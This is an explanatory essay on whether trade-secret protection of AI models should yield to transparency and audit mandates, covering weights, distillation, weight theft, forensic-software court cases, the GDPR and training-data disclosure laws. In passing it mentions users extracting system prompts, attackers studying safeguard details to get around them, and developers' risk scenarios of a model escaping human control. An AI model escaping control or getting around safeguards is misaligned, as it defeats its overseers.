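# Should trade-secret protection of AI models yield to transparency and audit mandates?

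## What trade-secret law protects in an AI model, and the case for secrecy

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Familiar examples are recipes, customer lists and manufacturing processes. AI companies rely on trade-secret law to protect their models' weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up a trained model), the training data and the methods used to turn that data into a working product. A trade secret does not have to be registered or examined by any office, and it has no fixed term.

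This secrecy has become contentious because automated systems now affect people's rights, for instance by cutting disabled people's home-care hours, and because developers of the largest models warn of severe dangers. Critics want courts, regulators and the public to be able to check these systems, and see trade-secret claims as an obstacle. Developers and some legal scholars answer that forced disclosure would destroy the return on investment and help rivals and thieves. A legislature can order disclosure to the person a system has affected, to the public, or in confidence to an auditor or regulator. How much such an order would harm a developer depends on what the law protects and which facts about a model are worth stealing.

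### The legal test

Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, requires member states to protect "undisclosed information" that meets three conditions. People in the relevant field must not generally know the information or have ready access to it; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and the person in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) repeats these conditions almost word for word. The American definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), requires "reasonable measures" of secrecy and "independent economic value, actual or potential" that comes from others not knowing the information. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let their owners sue in federal court.

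The 2016 act also changed who must not know a piece of information for it to count as a trade secret, which matters for facts about safety. The older wording required that the information be unknown to "the public", while the present wording in the United States Code requires that it be unknown to other people who could profit from disclosing or using it, which in practice usually means competitors.

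Neither system gives the holder a monopoly. American law forbids acquiring a secret by theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy, and it forbids knowingly using or passing on what someone else acquired that way. It expressly permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. The European directive also creates no exclusive right, and it does not affect national or EU rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A European disclosure mandate therefore does not breach the directive, and the question is whether legislators should pass one. In the United States, the Constitution's Takings Clause is a stricter limit on such mandates, because it requires compensation when the government seizes or destroys private property.

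### What in a model can qualify

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret most easily. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) described a leading model's weights as a file of several terabytes. (Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) Whoever obtains that file has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A developer that restricts access to the file can easily meet every part of the definition.

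Trade-secret law developed on the assumption that somebody at the company knows the secret, but the owner of an AI model cannot read what it owns. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, John Villasenor (2025), who teaches law and engineering at UCLA, argued before a House subcommittee that ownership does not depend on such knowledge. He imagined an employee who has an AI system print out an algorithm it developed by itself, leaves the company without reading the printout, and builds a competing product from it. It would be strange to tell the old employer that it had lost nothing, and the statutes require that outsiders not know the secret but do not require that the owner know it. Suing is harder, because a plaintiff must describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant to answer. This should be a small problem when a thief has copied the weights file, since the file itself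 identifies the secret, but a serious one when the company alleges that a rival copied a method contained in the weights.

Architecture (the design of the network) and training recipes can qualify too, but they are hard to keep secret. Toner calls them "algorithmic secrets" and notes that one may be a single sentence in an internal message. Researchers also remember them when they change employers. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, facts an employee has memorized may be trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills are not. The European directive makes a similar exception. The line between a training trick and an engineer's skill is far from obvious. Trade-secret law also doesn't stop a rival from using a trick it discovered independently.

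Much training data is text that anyone can read on the web. A developer can still claim the collection as a trade secret, even if every page in it is public, because TRIPS and the directive cover information that is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The claim is stronger for material that exists nowhere else, such as commissioned examples and human rankings of a model's answers. It is stronger still for data-filtering methods, the rules by which a developer decides which text to keep, because a finished model reveals little about them. Villasenor counts the process of selecting training data as protectable, and a law-firm article, Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era*, lists data pipelines among the assets best suited to secrecy.

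The same article lists prompts. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before each conversation. Its claim to legal protection is weaker because users have often gotten models to reveal theirs. If any customer can lawfully extract a prompt in an afternoon, it is arguably "readily ascertainable" and would then fail the American test, however carefully the company guards its own copy.

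Test questions and test results need to be considered separately. The questions in a private test are valuable only while they are secret, because a model that had trained on them would score well without having the ability being tested. Villasenor would also protect what a developer learns in testing about how to improve performance. But a bare result, such as the share of trials in which a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, does not help a competitor build anything. Keeping it secret may be valuable to the developer only because customers and regulators would dislike it. The American wording since 2016 fits that kind of value badly, though a company could still argue that a rival's sales team would profit from the number. The European directive is broader. Under its preamble, information has commercial value if disclosing it is likely to harm the holder's business or financial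 interests, which could include an embarrassing score.

### Why patents and copyright leave a gap

A patent offers about twenty years of exclusivity in return for publishing how the invention works. That suits a developer poorly if its methods change every few months and it could hardly tell whether a rival was using a patented training technique inside the rival's own data center. The Mondaq article points out that AI is also harder to patent in Europe because the law excludes some subject matter and requires a technical effect.

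Copyright protects expression, and Article 9(2) of TRIPS excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" (Japan Patent Office, *TRIPS AGREEMENT 3*). It therefore covers source code but not the training method that the code carries out. Protection for weights is doubtful, because an optimization process chose the numbers and no person expressed anything through them. People other than the developer own the copyright in much of the training data.

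Unlike patents and copyright, a trade secret does not survive publication. TRIPS requires protection only "so long as" the information stays secret. Under the directive, even people who saw a secret in court no longer have to keep it confidential once it is generally known in the field. A leaker may owe damages, but a court cannot restore the secrecy of a training recipe that the industry already knows, and a successful appeal against a disclosure order comes too late if the disclosure has already happened. The developer loses protection only for what it publishes, however. Villasenor observes that companies with "open" models commonly release the weights but withhold the data, the source code and the methods.

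### The developers' reasons

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

The first reason rests on an argument about investment. Training is expensive and copying is cheap, so a company that must show rivals its methods pays for research that everyone profits from. The European directive's preamble uses the same reasoning and expresses concern that misappropriation deprives innovators of "first-mover returns". Villasenor argues that expansive transparency rules would force American companies to give up what distinguishes them, and that foreign regulators have less reason than American ones to care about the damage. The investment argument is sound for weights, recipes and curated data, but it gives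 little reason to protect information that a competitor could not use.

The safety reason for secrecy is that published instructions for building a powerful model also reach people who would misuse it. This reason too covers weights and methods, and it extends to the details of safeguards, which an attacker could study to get around them. The leading developers' safety frameworks (their published accounts of how they test for and limit catastrophic risks) include scenarios in which a model helps amateurs carry out bioterrorist attacks or escapes human control. These risks are a reason to keep the weights secret, but they are at least as good a reason for someone outside the company to know the test results.

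### Distillation

The most discussed threat to developers' secrets in 2026 is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier opens accounts with a commercial AI service and sends it many prompts chosen to exercise the ability it wants, such as programming. It saves the answers and trains its own model, the "student", to produce answers like those of the original model, the "teacher". The copier does not break into anything and never sees the teacher's weights, because black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, is enough.

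Google researchers developed an early form of distillation in 2015 for models that recognized images and speech, and developers routinely use it on their own products. Toner notes that Google's cheaper Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models. Developers object to distillation by competitors, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described publicly in early 2026. Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. The day after Toner's hearing in April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress.

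These figures count attempts at distillation, as identified by the companies themselves. How much the student models gained is less clear. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, and she stresses that it cannot reproduce a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some stages of training, mainly the creation of training data.

Whether distillation violates trade-secret law is unsettled. The three American companies treated it as a breach of their terms of service. Toner says only that it could count as improper acquisition, to the extent that it lets a competitor recreate training data. A defendant in an American court would point out that reverse engineering is lawful and that the developer sold the outputs to the public. The developer would answer that using accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which the statute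 lists among improper means. In Europe the outcome would depend largely on the contract, because the directive protects people who study a product only if no valid duty restricts them.

Distillation supports only a fairly narrow argument against disclosure mandates. It exploits the product on sale, so a developer is equally exposed however much it publishes about its safety testing. A rule that forced developers to show customers more of a model's output, such as the full working behind each answer, could increase that exposure.

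### Stealing weights and disclosing facts

Theft of the weights is much worse for a developer than distillation, because the thief gets the model itself and can modify it freely, including its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain its weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable states. According to Toner's summary, it found that companies could make many improvements immediately, while others would need years of heavy investment.

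Thieves have already taken lesser secrets. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, under the Economic Espionage Act for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers. The thieves broke into a company's systems or worked inside the company, and none needed a government filing.

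The risk of disclosure depends on what is disclosed. A test score, or a statement of the values a developer trains its model to follow, does not give a thief a model to run. A training recipe helps a competent rival considerably, even if it is only a sentence long. A description of the locks on the data center is useless to a rival engineer but very useful to someone planning to break in.

### How far the protection should reach

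Villasenor's sharpest objection to reporting duties is that the reports could help hackers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have required developers to report the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the weights of certain large models, along with the location and computing power of large clusters. Villasenor told Congress that a government database of this information would immediately have become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers, who could then use it to break into the companies. He cited the hack of US government personnel records, exposed in 2015, which affected 21.5 million people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

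This argument is convincing about security arrangements, but Villasenor extends it to most compelled disclosure of secrets to government. He is even warier of rules that demand details of a system's inner workings before anyone has found a fault. He still sees a role for transparency, provided that companies can comply without putting their secrets at risk, and he thinks government should promise confidentiality for whatever it must collect. He also thinks secrecy should not shield a developer from liability, because courts can use protective orders, which let named people see confidential material and forbid them to share it outside the case.

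Toner told the same subcommittee in 2025, in testimony that CSET published, that protecting developers' secrets and monitoring what they build "do not need to be in tension". In her 2026 testimony, she says developers should share the results of tests for capabilities and risks, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and data on how far AI is automating their own research. She argues that very little of this overlaps with weights, architecture, training recipes or full datasets, which she would leave protected. She responds to the fear of espionage by arguing that spies can already reach sensitive information on company servers, so what matters is how much risk another copy adds and how well its new holder guards it.

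Toner's distinction is the most useful one in the debate, though it is unclear in places. The Mondaq article lists safety guardrails among the assets suited to secrecy, but a full account of why a developer trusts its guardrails would describe how they work. Rivals could also learn from data on automated research where a company is pulling ahead. She allows for redacting passages before publication and for sending some material only to government or an auditor.

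Other scholars think the law has grown too broad. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Burcu Kilic, 2024) brings together much of this criticism. In 1939 an influential American summary of the law described a trade secret as a process or device for continuous use in a business. Kilic relies on the work of Amy Kapczynski, a Yale law professor, who traces how the definition expanded until almost any valuable information a company holds might qualify. Sonia Katyal and Charles Tait Graves object that companies now assert secrecy against journalists, researchers and citizens, when the law's purpose was to restrain competitors. Kilic's examples come mostly from other industries. Fracking companies in Texas claimed trade-secret or proprietary protection 10,120 times in reports covering 12,140 operations between April 2011 and December 2012. Lyft persuaded a Seattle trial court that ride counts by zip code were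 trade secrets, but the state's supreme court later overturned the injunction.

These criticisms concern information that outsiders need to judge a system's effects, such as error rates, inputs and the rules behind benefits decisions. They do not show that publishing this information requires giving anyone outside the company its weights. Kilic goes further than the others on one point, since she objects to broad protection for source code, algorithms and datasets as such and wants public-interest exceptions written into the law.

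Jeanne Fromer of New York University argued in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (2019) that leaks used to keep trade secrecy from overpowering the patent system, which makes inventors publish. Secrets got out when workers changed jobs and when rivals took products apart. She argued that both leaks stop when software runs on the owner's servers and machines replace workers. Her argument covers methods and models, which Toner would protect. At the largest AI developers, however, secrets still leak. Researchers change jobs and take methods with them, and secrets can now also leak through distillation, which was hardly possible when she wrote.

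The least settled part of the dispute is whether innovation needs this protection at all. Some of the scholars Kilic cites hold that contract and tort law would protect confidences well enough without a separate property right. Mark Lemley, whom she also quotes, defends trade secrets as a form of intellectual property that encourages innovation and leaves competitors and departing employees more freedom than the older theories did. Well-funded companies have released model weights, so some investment survives the publication of a finished model. But those companies keep their data and methods secret, so their releases don't show whether investment would survive the publication of everything.

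### What international bodies have done

TRIPS leaves states considerable room to limit trade-secret protection. Kilic recounts that American negotiators failed to get it to recognize trade secrets as property. Article 39 instead builds on the law of unfair competition and never mentions an "owner". She reads Article 8, which lets members promote the public interest in sectors vital to their development, as a basis for exceptions covering AI. Article 39 restricts disclosure of the test data that governments require before approving new drugs and farm chemicals, but permits it "where necessary to protect the public". It has no equivalent restriction for tests of AI models.

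The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has studied the subject but has not legislated on it. In a 2020 issues paper, WIPO asked whether trade-secret law strikes the right balance between protecting AI innovation and other people's interest in access to data and algorithms, but did not answer the question. WIPO (2024) calls trade secrecy one of the crucial forms of protection for digital technology in *Trade secrets and digital objects*, the part of its trade-secret guide that covers data, algorithms and code. The program of WIPO's October 2026 forum for judges included the misappropriation of trade secrets involving AI and the burden of proving it.

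WIPO held its first annual forum on AI and intellectual property in Geneva on November 9 and 10, 2026. Its *Global Forum on IP and AI* lists trade secrets within the event's scope and states that the forum does not set norms, a function that stays with WIPO's standing committees. Xinhua's *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* (王, 2026) reports discussion of authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human likeness and the administration of intellectual property. Participants broadly agreed that the system must rebalance incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Unlike this work, TRIPS binds states, but it leaves them to decide what a developer must disclose.

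## Courts and people judged by secret algorithms

The narrowest way to limit a developer's secrecy is to disclose the secret to a person the system has affected, or to that person's expert. Much of the law on this comes from American criminal cases in which a program's output was part of the evidence and the defendants wanted its source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer to carry out.

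### How a request for source code proceeds

A defense lawyer who wants the code usually asks the prosecutor first, but the prosecutor may not have it because the vendor doesn't give it to customers. The lawyer then asks the judge to order disclosure or to issue a subpoena requiring the vendor to produce it. The vendor can claim trade-secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the holder of a secret refuse to disclose it in a court case. In New Jersey and California, the privilege does not apply if it would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

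The vendor has to show that the code is a trade secret. The defendant then has to show a specific need for the code, and the vendor can still object that a protective order would not keep it secret. The judge may refuse disclosure, allow it under a protective order or, rarely, allow it without restrictions.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court addressed all of these issues. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017 and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the gun and the mask.

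Such programs analyze samples that mix several people's DNA. A laboratory reads DNA at a fixed set of positions, where each person has one or two variants. In a mixture the variants overlap, and in a tiny sample some go undetected and false ones appear. The program models these effects and reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if an unrelated person contributed instead.

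No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecutors asked for a hearing on whether experts in the relevant fields generally accept it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for TrueAllele's source code, the outside software it relied on, and the records of its development and bugs.

Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret of about 170,000 lines, and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish it. The company still offered to let the defense expert, a systems engineer named Nathan Adams, inspect the code under supervision and take notes by hand, but he would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. Adams said he needed to run the program and consult specialists in other fields. The defense instead proposed a protective order with a stand-alone computer,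 sealed court filings, a ban on access by anyone with a stake in a competing product, and civil and criminal sanctions for violations.

The trial judge refused the request in June 2020, and the Appellate Division reversed him the following February. It considered whether expert testimony gave a rational basis for the request, how specific the request was, whether safeguards were available, and any other relevant facts. It found that Pickett had shown enough need and told the judge to order disclosure under a protective order. The appeal judges knew of no case that had imposed terms as rigid as the company's. A model order for patent suits in the federal court in Northern California contains no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Perlin had estimated that reading the code would take eight years, and the judges used this against the company because it meant a visit with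 pen and paper would be of little use.

### Chubbs and Loomis

The California Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result about the same program six years earlier, in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). The case is usually called Chubbs, after Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had charged with a 1977 murder. One laboratory had found a match to a DNA profile that would occur in about one in 10,000 African Americans. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The two figures measure different things, but the gap was reason enough to ask how TrueAllele had produced its figure.

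The trial judge ordered Perlin to produce the code and was willing to issue a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecution refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order, finding that Chubbs's expert had called the code essential without explaining how he would use it and that the defense already had manuals, patent documents and published articles. The court added that the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not entitle a defendant to privileged material before trial. According to slides from Cybergenetics, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received seven years and eight months.

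The two courts applied similar tests, and much of the difference between their rulings comes from the evidence of need. Adams wrote 24 pages on what he would examine and why. But the demand for specifics is partly circular, because a defendant cannot say which error he expects to find in code he has not seen. Pickett's lawyers instead pointed to errors in similar software, which they could do only because earlier defendants had won access.

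The vendor's slides also show how much a program's design affects its results. On the Chubbs data, nine methods gave likelihood ratios from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. All nine results favored the prosecution. The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, since some methods use less of the data.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a secret algorithm's risk score at sentencing. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit further crimes, had rated Eric Loomis high-risk, and he received six years in prison. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept the weighting of the factors secret. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because he could not check its accuracy. The court upheld the sentence because he could verify the answers and public records that went into the score,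 and because the score had not determined the sentence. It required future presentence reports with COMPAS scores to include a warning about the program's secrecy and other limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case.

Checking an algorithm's inputs is a poor substitute for knowing how it weights them. Michaels (2023), in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, describes a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a flawed risk score. He found an error in the input data but could not prove that it mattered, because the developer treated the weights as trade secrets.

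### Wexler's case against the privilege

That example comes from the law professor Rebecca Wexler, who argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that trade secrets should have no privilege in criminal cases. She called the privilege harmful to defendants, ahistorical and unnecessary.

Criminal defendants cannot challenge evidence if they don't know how a program produced it. Identical rules of evidence also hurt them more than they hurt companies in civil suits. This is because the scope of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, differs vastly between civil and criminal cases, as Wexler points out in a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted.

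Pamela Samuelson's review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, traces the history of the trade-secret privilege, which courts at first did not recognize. In the early twentieth century, Judge Learned Hand opposed the privilege because he valued finding the truth over commercial secrecy, while John Wigmore, who wrote a treatise on evidence, supported it. A model code eventually adopted Wigmore's position, but only for civil litigation. California adopted a criminal version in 1991 to keep secrets from the public during trials, and Chubbs was the first appellate decision to use it to keep information from a defendant. Two-thirds of states now have some trade-secret privilege in their evidence rules, according to Written Description. This history undermines the defense of the privilege as an old tradition, but it doesn't show that the privilege is a bad rule.

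Wexler's claim that the privilege is unnecessary therefore matters most. Trade-secret law is aimed at competitors, and a murder defendant is unlikely to compete with a forensic software company. Judges can already reject abusive requests and use protective orders for the rest. She answers the objection that developers would stop investing by arguing that prizes and government grants could also pay for such software.

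### Leaks, tests and what reviewers have found

Vendors answer that protective orders can fail. Perlin told the California court that anyone with the source code could easily copy a program on which his company had spent millions of dollars over 20 years. An expert who leaks code risks punishment for contempt of court, though, and a judge can bar competitors' employees from seeing it. The Pickett opinion mentions several earlier court-ordered reviews of forensic software but no leaks from them.

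Wexler (2025), in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, proposed a way to judge this risk. Her test was meant for police methods kept secret, but it also suits vendors. A judge would ask how the holder protected the information before the dispute began, and would normally order disclosure if a protective order could match those safeguards. A company that had sent its code to contractors under an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have difficulty justifying a demand that the defense review it in a guarded room. Cybergenetics, which said it had never shown its code to outsiders, could ask for stricter safeguards. The same article shows that ending the trade-secret privilege would leave the law enforcement privilege in place. Police across the country kept phone-tracking devices called Stingrays secret for over a decade, and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases to avoid disclosing information about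 them.

The vendors' better argument is that testing a program reveals more than reading it. A laboratory can run the software on DNA mixtures of known composition and see whether it includes the right people. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted such studies in 2012, and the Chubbs court agreed. The Appellate Division was less persuaded by the 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The judges added that a breathalyzer reading can be compared with a blood test, whereas a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. Known mixtures can therefore show that a program points toward the right person, but they are weaker evidence that a likelihood ratio in the quintillions is right.

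Code reviews have a mixed record. The best example in their favor is FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge refused to block a subpoena for the code. Reviewers found an undocumented step that dropped some data from the calculation. The Appellate Division concluded that the program had overestimated the likelihood of guilt, and the city stopped using it.

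The court's other DNA example, STRmix, is much weaker. The court blamed coding faults for false results in 60 cases, but conceded elsewhere in its opinion that testing had revealed the program's errors before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal within two weeks. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey found that a defense expert had relied on newspaper reports for his claims about recalculated STRmix results. Cross-examination had shown his account to be inaccurate. He had made the same claims in a brief in *Pickett*.

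Caneiro also shows what happens when the defense gets the code. Two experts reviewed versions of STRmix under protective orders. Adams could not build a working copy during his three-day visit, and the judge faulted him for not asking the developer for help. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, had similar trouble, but he asked for help and got it. He called the code professional, although he had only skimmed most of it and was not looking for bugs. The judge admitted the DNA evidence and cited Martin's opinion among his reasons. This should reassure vendors, since access strengthened the case for their product.

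Adams hinted at flaws he had seen in earlier reviews but said that previous confidentiality terms prevented him from describing them. The Superior Court found him less credible because he did not substantiate them. Protective orders can thus keep one defendant's discovery from reaching the next, which makes the circular demand for specifics harder to meet.

### The comparison with patent cases

In patent suits, judges routinely order companies to show source code to the other side, which may be a direct competitor. In the smartphone litigation between Apple and Samsung, a federal court quoted by Michaels called producing code "disruptive, expensive, and fraught with monumental opportunities to screw up", yet held that a defendant must produce it when a patent holder asks, within the usual limits on burden and proportionality. Under a typical order, the other side inspects the code on a stand-alone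 computer, and the code's owner may watch.

Michaels concludes that the argument for disclosure should be stronger in criminal cases, because the defendant may lose his liberty and is much less likely to compete with the vendor. One difference favors vendors: a forensic vendor may be an outsider to the case, while the company whose code is in dispute in a patent suit is usually a party. But the forensic vendor has sold a product meant to generate evidence, and should expect courts to examine it.

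Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It would have barred vendors from using trade-secret privilege to withhold information from criminal defendants and required a federal agency to write testing standards for forensic software. Each bill died in committee, so the outcome still varies by state. In 2018 a California appeals court overturned an order to produce STRmix's program and code, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in 2022 although the defense had not seen its code.

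### Models that nobody wrote line by line

Programmers wrote the methods of TrueAllele and STRmix into the code, so a reviewer can compare the code with the published mathematics. A neural network's code may be short and ordinary, but its behavior depends on weights that nobody can read as instructions, so a defendant who won access only to the code would learn little.

The reasoning in Pickett still applies to learned models, because Adams mainly wanted to run the program, and the order also covered test records, bug reports and the change history. A defendant would need access to the exact version of the model used in the case, so that an expert could change the inputs and watch the results. Error rates for similar people or samples, and a description of the training data, would matter more than the code. In State v. Arteaga (2023), the same New Jersey court applied Pickett to facial recognition,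 which relies on learned models. It ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the search that had led police to him, including the system's design and error rates.

Michaels argues that AI tools are hard to recreate even after someone has examined their technical details, which would reduce the vendor's risk from disclosure. That may be true when only the documentation is disclosed, but someone who has the weights can copy the model. A judge could leave the weights on the vendor's computer and let the expert test the model by sending it inputs, although testing without access to the weights misses some faults.

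### Houston's teachers

Government agencies also use secret software outside the criminal courts. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program that estimates how much each teacher raises students' test scores, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The vendor, SAS, withheld its equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions from both the teachers and the district.

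In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. The Constitution forbids a state to take away property without due process, and a public employee's right to keep a job can count as property, so a teacher facing dismissal must have a fair chance to contest the reasons. These teachers could not find out whether a data-entry or coding error had lowered a score. The district also would not correct one teacher's score by itself, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

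The judge reasoned that if an agency's secret algorithm makes due process impossible, a court should strike down the agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone, so he did not propose to make SAS reveal anything. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The trial judge in Chubbs had followed similar logic when he excluded the DNA results. This remedy is attractive because a vendor can keep its secret as long as nobody uses the output against a person who cannot check it. However, it depends on a constitutional right against the government, which does not protect someone turned down by a private lender.

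### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against private companies too. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained this right on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Citing trade secrets, Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment fully. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed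 the result might be. A company can explain a learned model this way by rerunning it with altered inputs, without revealing the weights.

If the company believes that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

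The European procedure exposes the secret to fewer people than a protective order does, and the person affected doesn't have to hire a software expert. But nobody working for her can check for errors, so she depends on the authority's skill and diligence. The right also covers only automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A score that a judge consults as one factor among several, as in Loomis, would probably fall outside Article 22, and separate EU rules cover the use of personal data in criminal justice.

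## Laws that make developers publish

Disclosure under a protective order, or an explanation under the GDPR, informs one person about one decision. Publication reaches researchers, journalists, customers and copyright holders who have no case of their own. It also reaches competitors, and no judge can stop them from using what they read. A legislature that requires publication therefore must decide beforehand what developers may leave out.

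Voluntary disclosure by developers has been uneven. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they have made public about how they built their main model, what it can do and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. Some of the fall may be due to revised indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure than the companies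 with the strongest models.

### Two duties to summarize training data

The European Union and California both have laws on training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope and help copyright holders enforce their rights, but it need not be technically detailed, so that trade secrets stay protected.

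The European Commission turned this compromise into a template in July 2025, and the detail it requires depends on where the data came from. A developer must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data it used for a given type of content. If it licensed text or pictures from rightsholders, it need only say so and give the types of content covered. If it scraped web pages, it must name its crawlers, give the collection period and list the 10 percent of domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data or on the outputs of other models.

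The template leaves out most of what a competitor would want. It does not require developers to name their licensing partners, say in what proportions they mixed their sources, or give their detailed filtering rules. Developers report the total amount of data only in very wide bands. One band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The European duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

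California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the developer of any generative AI system offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the system's datasets, covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, when it was collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or federal defense work are exempt. The statute has no exemption for trade secrets.

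The lack of a trade-secret exemption makes California's law look harsher than the European one, but California doesn't require a list of domains. The term "high-level" also lets developers withhold much of what an exemption would protect, though nobody knows exactly how much. A guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, leaves open whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The statute sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement.

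### What the summaries have revealed

The California summaries have so far revealed little. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's uses similarly broad groups. Popular AI explains that an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's model Grok trained on her drawings might learn of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but she cannot search the summary for her drawings.

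Copyright holders wanted enough detail to find out whether a developer had copied particular works. When the European template appeared, a coalition of creators' and publishers' organizations called the EU's package of rules for these models a missed opportunity. The list of domains helps a newspaper or a large picture library, but a photographer's small website is probably among the 90 percent of domains that a developer may leave out.

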